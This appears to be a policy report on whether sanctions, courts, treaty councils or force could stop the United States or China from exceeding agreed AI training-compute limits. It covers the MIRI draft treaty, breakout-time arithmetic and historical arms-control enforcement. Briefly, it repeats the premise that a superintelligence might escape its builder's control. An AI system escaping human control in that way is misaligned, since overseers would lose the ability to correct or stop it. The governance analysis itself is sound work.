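# Can Any Enforcement Bind a Great Power That Violates AI Compute Limits?

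## What would it mean to enforce a compute limit against the United States or China?

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Developers have built more capable systems largely by using more of it, so several groups of researchers have proposed an international agreement to cap it, led by the United States and China, where most leading AI development takes place. A compute limit is an agreed cap on either the amount of calculation in one training run or the number of AI chips a country may hold outside monitoring. Enforcement is what other parties do to stop, punish or reverse a violation once they know about it. Each government could hold its own companies to a limit through its regulators, courts and police, but no one has comparable authority over the two governments themselves.

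### Why the cap falls on training

Computers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 989 trillion of them a second at a standard level of precision. A single H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), so developers link thousands of chips together and finish in weeks or months.

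Capping what a model can do would make more sense, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Parties can define and count operations in advance, so they can use these as a stand-in. Compute is also easier to limit because AI chips are expensive and specialised and come from a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them.

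Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year, so a fixed ceiling would allow more capable models every year. They propose restricting some AI research as well and letting officials revise the ceiling.

Proposals also differ widely on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found four with a hard cap on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the lowest cap because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think a cap set too high would be far worse than one set too low.

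### The limits in one draft agreement

Their text is the most fully worked example, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, published it in November 2025. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would form the agreement's first Executive Council, and a technical body under them would track chips and review training runs. The main limits are these:

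| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training below those ceilings | Above 10^22 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| Holding a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Cluster must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

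An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. The limit on chips backs up the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at a realistic pace, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A university laboratory could therefore train small models on unmonitored chips, but a prohibited run on the same equipment would take a very long time.

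Developers already train models above the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. Arms control has precedents for such limits, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The MIRI draft, by contrast, leaves most chips in place so that people can keep using existing AI services, and monitors check what the chips are doing.

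This choice matters for enforcement because a government that decided to break the limit would need no new invention and, at first, no new equipment. By the same arithmetic that gives two years for 16 chips, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, ignoring the losses from linking so many chips. Passing the ceiling does not by itself produce something dangerous, though. If the dangerous scale were 10^27 FLOP, 100,000 H100s would need about four months. Breakout time, the time a violator needs to finish the prohibited activity, could thus be a day or several months, depending on the dangerous scale, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties scrapped existing chips and the factories behind them. They kept the chips anyway to preserve the benefits of current AI, and they are optimistic that verification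 and political will could stop "rogue states". It is unclear whether that optimism extends to a member of the Executive Council.

### Finding a violation and responding to it

Enforcement can mean finding out that a party has cheated, which arms control specialists call verification, or doing something about it. Scher and colleagues distinguish the two, noting that their methods for catching secret violations would do nothing to prevent open ones.

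In an open violation, a government sends the foreign inspectors home from its declared data centres and starts a run of 10^26 FLOP. The other parties know within hours, which leaves only the question of how they will respond.

Most technical work on compute agreements deals with secret violations. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into keeping monitored chips from prohibited use, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They judge the last to be the weak point. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because buildings of that size with such large cooling plants are unusual. But an installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. They note that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.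 If a government actively hides its facilities, though, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even a site at the low end of that range could complete a run above the MIRI ceiling in little more than a day.

Their analysis ends when a violation is discovered. It leaves open what response should follow and what would make that response frightening enough to deter. From here on, this report assumes that the other power has found the violation and is confident of it. This assumption favours enforcement, since any doubt about the facts makes a response harder to organise. It also isolates the part of the problem that better satellites and inspectors cannot fix.

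The timing of a response also matters. Other parties can try to prevent or stop a training run, but once it finishes, the model is a file that its owner can copy and store in many places. Inspectors cannot verify its destruction the way they can watch a missile being cut up. Scher and colleagues want to stop early for a related reason. Once a dangerous model exists, they argue, an agreement must control the running of models as well as their training, which would take much more invasive monitoring.

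### Three senses of "bind"

Saying that an agreement binds a great power may mean that the country has a legal duty to keep the limit, that others could force it to, or that keeping it is in the country's own interest. An agreement can bind in one sense without binding in the others.

The simplest sense of enforcement is legal. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, each party agrees not to conduct training above the ceilings or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. This duty gives other parties grounds for complaint and officials inside the country a reason to object, but it does not by itself stop the training.

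Outside coercion means that other states do the violator enough harm that it stops, or physically prevent the violation. The draft also provides for this, with measures that range from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Coercion requires someone able to carry it out and willing to accept the consequences.

A party's own interest binds it if breaking the agreement would leave it worse off even if nobody punished it. A government might believe that superintelligence would escape its builder's control, making victory in the race a disaster for the winner. The MIRI draft rests on this belief and treats a race to superintelligence as one that every side would lose. A government without this fear might still prefer a world in which both powers hold back to one in which neither does.

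That second motive brings interest close to coercion, because the violator loses through something the other side does. But a state that imposes sanctions or bombs a data centre accepts losses and risks in order to punish, while a state that answers a violation by restarting its own training (reciprocity, in the language of arms control) merely stops restraining itself, and may be glad to. The threat to restart is therefore easier to believe. It may still not be enough to hold a party back, especially one that expects to finish first.

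If both countries stayed under 10^24 FLOP for ten years, their compliance alone would not show whether the law, fear of punishment or a lack of desire to go further had kept them there. The informative historical cases are the ones in which a party wanted to cheat or did cheat.

### What sets a great power apart

Scher and colleagues support their provisions on force with cases in which other states acted against a weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors oversaw the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and a bombing campaign followed in 1998 when Iraq failed to comply. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran several times over its nuclear programme. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The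 Security Council also sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. None of these targets was a great power, and the record is mixed even against weaker states, since Scher and colleagues concede that the penalties did not stop North Korea.

Four features would make the United States or China a harder target.

The United States and China are both permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, so either could veto sanctions against itself like those the Council imposed on Iran and North Korea. The MIRI draft would have a similar problem, because its Executive Council acts by consensus and the accused country could be one of its two members.

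The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran without fear of nuclear retaliation, but anyone who attacked a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would have to guess how the country would interpret an attack on its territory.

They also have the world's two largest economies, so sanctions on either would hurt the sanctioning countries' own exporters, banks and consumers much more than sanctions on a small economy do. Those countries' governments would have to keep the sanctions in place for as long as the violation lasted.

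The last feature, which is specific to AI, is that each power already has a large stock of chips on its own soil. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and it attributed a further 1.12 million to China. A great power that breaks a compute limit starts with the equipment already installed, whereas Iraq and Iran had to acquire or build much of what their programmes needed, which gave other states years to intercept shipments and hit construction sites.

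None of the four features is unique to the United States and China. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and Russia has both nuclear weapons and a veto. But only the United States and China combine all four on anything like this scale, and the same strengths make them the natural enforcers of the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by both could draw in nearly every other state and suppress AI projects outside the agreement. That is plausible if the violator is France or India. If it is one of the two leaders, however, the coalition loses a large part of its strength to the violator, and enforcement falls mainly on the remaining leader and whichever allies will follow it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the Security Council will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests, but they say less about what happens when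 it no longer does.

### Evidence by analogy, and four possible answers

The United States and China have no compute limit between them. The closest thing to one, as of late November 2026, is a promise of "joint guardrails" on AI, which President Trump announced without details after meeting President Xi, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Nobody has ever broken or enforced such a limit, so the evidence has to come from other cases, chiefly from arms control treaties that great powers violated, and from sanctions, export controls and sabotage.

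The analogies are imperfect, and the differences make AI limits harder to enforce in some ways and easier in others. A secret weapons programme usually takes years, while a prohibited training run might take days. Companies, rather than armies, own much of the hardware. But few weapons have depended on a supply chain as narrow as the one for AI chips, and a very large data centre is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues caution that the treaties they cite as precedents show states can agree to a measure and carry it out, but do not guarantee that it will achieve its purpose with AI.

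There are four broad answers to whether anything could make a great power comply. The first is that coercion works, because sanctions, a supply cutoff (refusing a country the chips, machines, parts or materials it needs) or the threat of force could hurt a great power more than cheating would help it. The second is that threats of mutual sabotage work. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed situation in which each power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance and therefore does not make one. The third is that shared interest would sustain the limits without an outside enforcer, for as long as both governments preferred mutual restraint to a race. The fourth is that nothing would stop a great power determined to exceed the limit, and an agreement could at most delay the attempt or make it public.

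## When would the threat of a penalty outweigh the gain from cheating?

Detecting a breach of a compute limit does not by itself penalize the violator. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, started from the same observation in his work on enforcement in 1960 and 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret explosion. Iklé asked what would happen after one was detected.

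### Four consequences of being caught

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military and political measures that go beyond restoring it. He developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, compared with the following forty years of arms control.

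Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly and its anger rarely causes losses that a government would notice. A prohibited training run would probably provoke even less anger than a nuclear test, since it produces no explosion or fallout.

He had more hope for political and economic sanctions, though he thought they would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one. He also doubted that the injured country would keep them up, since it might have more important plans involving the violator. After a compute violation, for example, the United States and China would still have trade and Taiwan to discuss.

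Iklé described the weakness of military steps that merely restore the earlier balance from the cheater's point of view: "heads you lose, tails we're even." The violator gains an advantage if it isn't caught, and if it is, the other side resumes whatever it had given up, which leaves both where they would have been without a treaty. Restarting one's own large training runs would be such a step, and the violator would still keep its head start.

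Iklé therefore wanted injured states to go further by treating a violation as evidence of hostile intentions, abandoning negotiated restraint with the violator and building up their forces, so that the violator risked ending up weaker than before it cheated. The enforcer would have to spend more on defence and face a more intense arms competition. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice" and thought that only states visibly determined to make it could deter violations.

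A threat to retaliate could be harder to believe with AI, because a government that signed a compute limit out of fear of superintelligence would have to answer a violation by building towards superintelligence itself. Roberts describes a similar difficulty with biological weapons. The United States gave up its own in 1969 and saw little deterrent value in them, so it would not rebuild its arsenal in response to Russian violations of the biological weapons ban.

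### What forty years of practice added

By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and many of the treaties had their own bodies for handling complaints. States had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. Roberts thought that military strikes were now an option against some violators, whereas Iklé had written with mutual nuclear destruction in mind. Yet Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, except where the violating country had changed its regime, as in Russia. He judged that the problem had hardly changed, although its context had changed fundamentally.

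Roberts was optimistic partly because the worst violators of the time, Iraq and North Korea, were not peers of the United States, so the major powers could act against them together. But although the permanent members of the Security Council at first agreed on disarming Iraq, some came to care more about resuming the oil trade. By early 1998 Iraq had divided the Council enough to prevent military action. Iraq is a weaker example of failed enforcement than it seemed to Roberts, since the search after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles. It is still good evidence that a coalition's will to punish fades, even when the target is weak and most of the coalition has little to fear from it.

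Roberts also noticed that states rarely help punish cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's. More states might help punish a compute violation if their governments believed that superintelligence endangered everyone. If they saw the violation as just another part of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, many would stay out of it.

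### A simple model of the decision

Iklé's argument can be written as a comparison between two expected values. Let V be the value of the prize to the violator and s the chance that it finishes before anyone stops it. Let p be the chance that others detect the cheating, e the chance that they then impose the penalty, and C what the penalty costs the violator. Cheating pays when

s × V > p × e × C

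To deter the violator, C must therefore exceed s × V ÷ (p × e). Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers here are only illustrations. In this example, the prize is worth 100 (V = 100), and the violator thinks it has an even chance of finishing (s = 0.5) and a 90 percent chance of being caught (p = 0.9). If it sees a 30 percent chance that others will go through with the penalty (e = 0.3), the penalty must cost it more than about 185, nearly twice the value of the prize. If it sees a 90 percent chance, a penalty of about 62 is enough.

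| Violator's chance of finishing (s) | Penalty needed if e = 0.3 | Penalty needed if e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 185 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 333 | 111 |

Once detection is likely, improving it achieves little. Perfect detection would lower the 185 only to 167, while raising e from 0.3 to 0.4 would lower it to 139. The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the violator's chance of finishing.

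Threatening a harsher penalty may not deter better, because the violator's estimate of the chance that it will be imposed (e) tends to fall as the penalty (C) rises. Suppose one power threatens war over a data centre. If the violator puts the harm at 10,000 but sees one chance in a thousand of war, the expected penalty is 10. A penalty of 100 that it considers 90 percent likely gives an expected penalty of 90. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. His examples are closer inspection and the suspension of market access. These measures are believable because the enforcer loses little by imposing them, but for the same reason they may be too small to deter a government that expects to gain a lot from cheating.

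Whether leaders would carry out harsher threats is less clear. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concedes that they might refuse to commit to military force, but argues that leaders worried enough about AI to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others. This seems right for the leaders who sign the agreement. But their successors may be less worried, and even the signatories might fear war with a nuclear power more than they fear its training run.

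The size of C is also uncertain when the violator is a great power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that material penalties would matter little and that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A reputation for keeping agreements is valuable partly because it keeps other countries willing to trade. Finke points out that nobody knows whether countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with countries that lack it. A government that expected AI to make it largely self-sufficient might therefore care little about damaging its reputation.

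### What the model leaves out

The formula applies the penalty whether or not the violator succeeds, which is probably its most serious error. A government that finishes first may become too powerful to punish. If so, the penalty falls only on failed attempts, and the expected gain from cheating outweighs the expected penalty when s × V > (1 − s) × p × e × C. With an even chance of finishing, this doubles the necessary penalties from 185 and 62 to 370 and 123. With a 90 percent chance, they rise to about 3,300 and 1,100. It is hard to imagine a believable penalty more than ten times as large as the prize.

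The model also assumes that a government loses nothing by keeping the agreement. A government that suspected its rival of a hidden training run might also cheat for fear of falling behind, even if it had no wish to win. Conversely, a government might value mutual restraint for its own sake or fear the system it would be building, and then V could be negative.

All five quantities are beliefs held by a few people in one capital, who may judge gains and penalties differently from the enforcers. According to Roberts, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il gained domestic legitimacy from confrontation. Some of what Washington meant as punishment may therefore have helped them.

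Finally, the formula describes the decision to start cheating. Once a violation is under way, a penalty gives the violator a reason to stop only if stopping would end the penalty. American leaders hinted in the 1990s that sanctions on Iraq would stay until Saddam Hussein fell, even if inspectors declared the country free of banned weapons. Roberts says this isolated the United States on the Security Council. It also left Iraq's government with less to gain from disarming.

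### How long a violator would need

The chance of finishing, s, depends mostly on whether the violator's training run takes longer than the other side's response. The length of the run, or breakout time, is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the violator's chips can perform each second.

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its top speed in a low-precision number format, which gives about 10^15 useful operations per second. That assumption favours the violator when thousands of chips work together, because chips lose time waiting for data from one another. A more cautious figure is 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40 percent of the chip's rated speed at standard precision. At that speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 2.9 days.

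| H100s in the run | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

At the faster rate, every time in the table would be 2.5 times shorter, so 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in the 28 hours given earlier. The chip count in the bottom row is close to the number of leading AI chips that Epoch AI attributes to China, although using all of them in a single run would be very difficult.

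These times cover only the main training run. Developers usually test their methods on smaller models first and refine the result afterwards. A government would then need to turn the finished model into a military or economic advantage. The times in the table are therefore lower bounds on the time between the first violation and any real gain. But a violator could do much of the testing legally beforehand, in runs below the ceiling.

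### The agreement's clocks

The proposed agreements also set time limits. In a post about countries that stay outside its agreement, MIRI envisages challenge inspections of suspected sites on a 24-hour timeline. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to travel from an international airport to any declared cluster within 12 hours. They would also require parties to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, so other parties could take an unannounced transfer as a warning that someone was assembling a larger cluster.

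If dangerous capabilities needed 10^26 FLOP, the violator had 100,000 chips, and inspectors arrived after a day, governments would have about four weeks left to act. If the violator had a million chips, they would have less than two days. Four weeks may be enough for an attack or a supply cutoff that governments had prepared beforehand, but it is very little time for negotiation. Disputes over nuclear treaties took years, and in 2001, after nearly a decade of pressure on Iraq and North Korea, Roberts judged that compliance had still not been restored in either country.

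Daley writes that once a developer has trained and copied a model, detection "provides information, not a warning." He wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious run, but neither helps unless somebody is ready to act on the result.

Withdrawal is much slower. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is longer than about a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey required. He bases the figure on how fast a country outside the agreement could build a data centre after acquiring enough chips for a run at the limit. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, and the shortest schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, so four months should let the members keep their lead over outsiders. But a member that already has 100,000 chips needs no construction time. It could begin a run of 10^26 FLOP on the day its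 notice expired and finish a month later.

MIRI's terms address this problem by requiring a withdrawing country to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters and other assets that could be used to build superintelligence. If it raced for superintelligence after leaving, the remaining members could still act against it. A government that followed this procedure would leave with very little breakout capacity. But one that wanted to race would have no reason to follow it, because it could keep its chips and start training. The notice period would then only help the other members show that it had broken the rules.

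### How better algorithms shorten the time

Barnett, who works at MIRI, cites estimates that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today. A violator with 100,000 H100s would have a breakout time of 29 days. If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, the breakout time drops to about 10 days after one year and 3 days after two. If the requirement falls sixtyfold each year, the breakout time is about 12 hours after one year and 12 minutes after two.

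After about four years at the slower rate, or 14 months at the faster one, the dangerous run would need less compute than MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. From then on, even perfect enforcement would not stop anyone from training the model unless the ceiling also fell. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either power could veto it there, so one preparing to break out could legally block the change.

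Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would reduce a breakout time of 29 days to 4. If the violator kept such a discovery secret, the other side would still be planning for 29 days.

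Smaller runs are also easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten call the scale at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden facilities to reach that point first. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would need around 290 days to complete a run at today's assumed requirement of 10^26 FLOP. After two years of threefold annual progress in algorithms, it would need about a month. Better algorithms therefore make a violator more likely to finish and less likely to be caught, and both changes raise the penalty needed to deter it.

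Scher and colleagues think their proposed restrictions on AI research are feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett believes any pause lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research, but he warns that tracking human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves, which AI companies are trying to make possible. A great power willing to break the training limit would probably break the research limit first, since a few hundred people in a classified laboratory are harder to find than a data centre.

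### Removing chips, or switching them off

Parties can lengthen breakout time by reducing the number of chips available. For a run of 10^26 FLOP to take a year, a country would need fewer than about 8,000 usable H100s. That is less than 1 percent of the leading chips attributed to China, and the United States would have to give up far more chips.

Switching chips off would be less drastic. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states power down or physically disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. This would also end the income and services that people get from existing AI, and it is more useful against secret cheating than open cheating. A government that expelled the inspectors could turn the power back on, so its breakout time would grow only by the time needed to reconnect the equipment. Destroying the chips or moving them to another country would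 delay the violator by the time needed to replace them.

The MIRI draft relies on gathering chips in a limited number of declared sites, where they are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Scher and colleagues argue that the prospect of losing the chips would discourage a violation. In the model, this lowers s, the violator's chance of finishing. If s fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the necessary penalty would drop from 185 to 37, even if the others had only a 30 percent chance of imposing it. Against a great power, though, disabling a site means sabotage or an attack on its territory, and the violator would again have to judge how likely that was.

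### Dashing for the finish

MIRI's post warns that a state outside the agreement may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before others stop it. The reasoning applies at least as well to a member with a large stock of chips. Deterrence becomes harder as the run proceeds. A government that began with an even chance of finishing might, three weeks into a four-week run, put its chances at 90 percent. The penalty needed to make it stop would have risen from 185 to 333. If it were already under sanctions that it did not expect to end, it would gain little by stopping and have a strong reason to hurry.

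The other power would then have to choose between stopping the run and starting its own. MIRI expects other countries to try sabotage, but says those with their own computing hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt they can stop the violator. Joining would also be the easier decision for the United States or China, because many people at home would probably support it.

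If both sides expect this, the agreement is fragile even when neither wants to break it. Each knows that the other might respond to a violation by racing, and that whoever starts first will be ahead. A false report of a hidden run could make one of them start.

The answer depends largely on how much a short lead is worth. Suppose China starts a 29-day run, the United States notices after a day, and American companies need another week to prepare an equal run. China finishes eight days earlier. If an eight-day lead gives little advantage, an American restart would nearly restore the balance, and the threat of one might deter China. Finke cites an estimate that American models are already about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and this lead has not allowed Washington to dictate terms to Beijing. But a model that could automate AI research might turn a lead of days into one that the other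 side could never close. Daley thinks that a leader who expected a lasting advantage would have no incentive to accept monitoring in the first place.

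## Who could rule that a great power had broken the agreement?

If American intelligence found a prohibited training run in China, the White House would not need a court to confirm it, and neither would Beijing in the opposite case. Other governments, such as Japan, Germany or South Korea, would lose trade by helping to punish either power, and would probably want confirmation from someone other than the violator's main rival before accepting that loss. They could look to the UN Security Council, an international court or a council created by the agreement itself.

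### The veto in the Security Council

Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a substantive decision by the Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. A country must also abstain when it is a party to the dispute, but only in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes under Chapter VI and on the settlement of local disputes through regional organisations. Sanctions and military action fall under Chapter VII, where an accused permanent member keeps its veto.

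Governments do not enforce even this narrow duty. In March 2014 the Council voted on a draft resolution that rejected the coming referendum on Crimea's status and urged Russia and Ukraine to settle their dispute through talks. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) places the draft within Chapter VI, so Russia arguably had to abstain. Russia vetoed it, and no Council member objected at the meeting to Russia taking part in the vote. Two years later Ukraine's representative complained that the rule was still "blatantly ignored".

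### Two great powers that lost in court

An international court has no permanent members, and both the United States and China have lost important cases.

In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and the CIA helped mine Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued in 1984 at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument, and stopped taking part. On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had violated international law and must end the violations and pay compensation.

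Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, the winner of a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua tried, and the United States vetoed a draft resolution in July. According to a United Nations table of that year's votes, it vetoed another on 28 October, when eleven members voted in favour and three abstained. The October draft called for compliance and noted that the United States was still financing military activities against Nicaragua, but it contained no penalties. Six days later the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, repeated the call by 94 votes to 3, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. Security Council Report's *The Rule of Law* (2016) found that the Council had rarely made use of its connection with the Court.

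The United States at first kept supporting the Contras. The House of Representatives had approved 100 million dollars for them two days before the ruling, and the aid became law that October. Later the United States did much of what the Court had ordered. Congress refused further military aid in early 1988, after a scandal over secret funding for the Contras and the start of a regional peace process. President George H. W. Bush lifted the trade embargo, which the Court had also found unlawful, after the Sandinistas lost the 1990 election. The new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid the compensation.

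In 2013 the Philippines challenged China's claims in the South China Sea under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China refused to take part. In July 2016 a tribunal of five arbitrators ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of that sea. It also ruled that China had built an artificial island at Mischief Reef, inside the Philippines' economic zone, without permission, and had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. The Convention makes the ruling binding but provides no body to enforce it.

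Beijing declared the award null and void on the day it came out and has kept its base on Mischief Reef, but it gave way on fishing for a while. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines two weeks before the award, set it aside to improve relations. After he visited Beijing that October, Chinese ships let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal. Relations worsened again under his successor, and in 2023 the Chinese coast guard laid a floating barrier at the shoal and fired water cannon at Philippine supply boats elsewhere in the disputed area.

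In both cases the loser partly complied when its relations with the winner improved or its domestic politics changed, and neither gave the ruling as its reason. Both winners stopped pressing the judgment once they wanted something else from the loser, much as Iklé had predicted injured states would. But Nicaragua and the Philippines were far weaker than the countries they sued, while a ruling about AI would have a great power behind it. The loser might take such a ruling more seriously, but the other power's ability to retaliate does not come from the court.

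A court also needs the consent of both sides to hear a case. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua dispute, and China has never given one. The two powers could include a clause in a compute agreement sending disputes to the Court, but neither of the drafts discussed below has one.

### Two designs for a council

The MIRI draft and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* both assign this decision to an Executive Council, but their voting rules are very different. *A Tentative Draft* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI. Most of its articles closely match those that Scher and colleagues published later.

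| | MIRI draft | Book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | The United States and China at first | 15: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten that the parties elect |
| Approving an inspection of a suspected site | Consensus | Majority |
| Finding a violation | Consensus | Majority |
| Position of an accused member | Keeps its vote and can block alone | Keeps its vote, but the others can outvote it |

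Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a complaint goes first to the accused country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The complainant can then turn to the Executive Council, which may ask the agreement's technical body to gather evidence. The Council may also order a challenge inspection, and the host country must give access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force.

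Even if everyone cooperated, inspectors might arrive six days after the complaint, and a violator with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. If the United States or China were accused, it would be unlikely to cooperate. A challenge inspection requires consensus, and no article excludes an accused member from the vote. The accused member would also have to approve the individual inspectors. Scher and colleagues say they hope the procedure is quick enough for countries to wait for a ruling before they act, but if the accused is a member of the Council, there might never be a ruling.

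The book's draft removes the veto. If all fifteen members voted, eight could order an inspection or find a violation against any country. An accused power could still defeat the vote by persuading seven of the other fourteen not to support it. More easily, it could prevent a vote by staying away with five other members, because the Council needs ten members present. China and the United States both have enough trade and aid to offer that this is a realistic danger. A rule that excluded the accused and counted absent members as present would reduce it.

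The majority rule would also let the Council make an emergency cut in the FLOP ceiling permanent, even if a power preparing to break out objected.

Getting the United States or China to sign would be difficult. Scher and colleagues give these two countries control because they regard both as indispensable and want decisions to require the agreement of as few parties as possible. The powers that founded the United Nations insisted on a veto for similar reasons. A treaty under which thirteen other countries could help to condemn the United States would struggle to win the two-thirds majority it needs in the US Senate, and China would probably dislike it just as much.

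The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both drafts cite as the model for their challenge inspections, has a more practical rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The United States and China have both accepted this rule. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, partly for fear of retaliation and the embarrassment of finding nothing.

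### Acting without a ruling

The MIRI draft lets a party respond to a suspected violation even if the Council is deadlocked. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the United States and China so that each can judge the other's compliance for itself. Under Article XII, a party with "credible evidence" of a violation may then take what the draft calls Protective Actions, without the Council's permission or a finding that a violation occurred.

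The procedure has several steps:

1. A party obtains credible evidence that a country is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. Any unauthorised training above the limits counts, because under Article II the parties assume that such training aims at superintelligence.
2. It tries trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
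3. If these fail, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or use military force against AI hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must limit harm to civilians where practical.
4. It publishes a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.
5. It stops once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has ended, the violator verifiably gives up or destroys the equipment, or it decides for itself that the threat has passed.
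6. The Executive Council reviews whether the action was justified.

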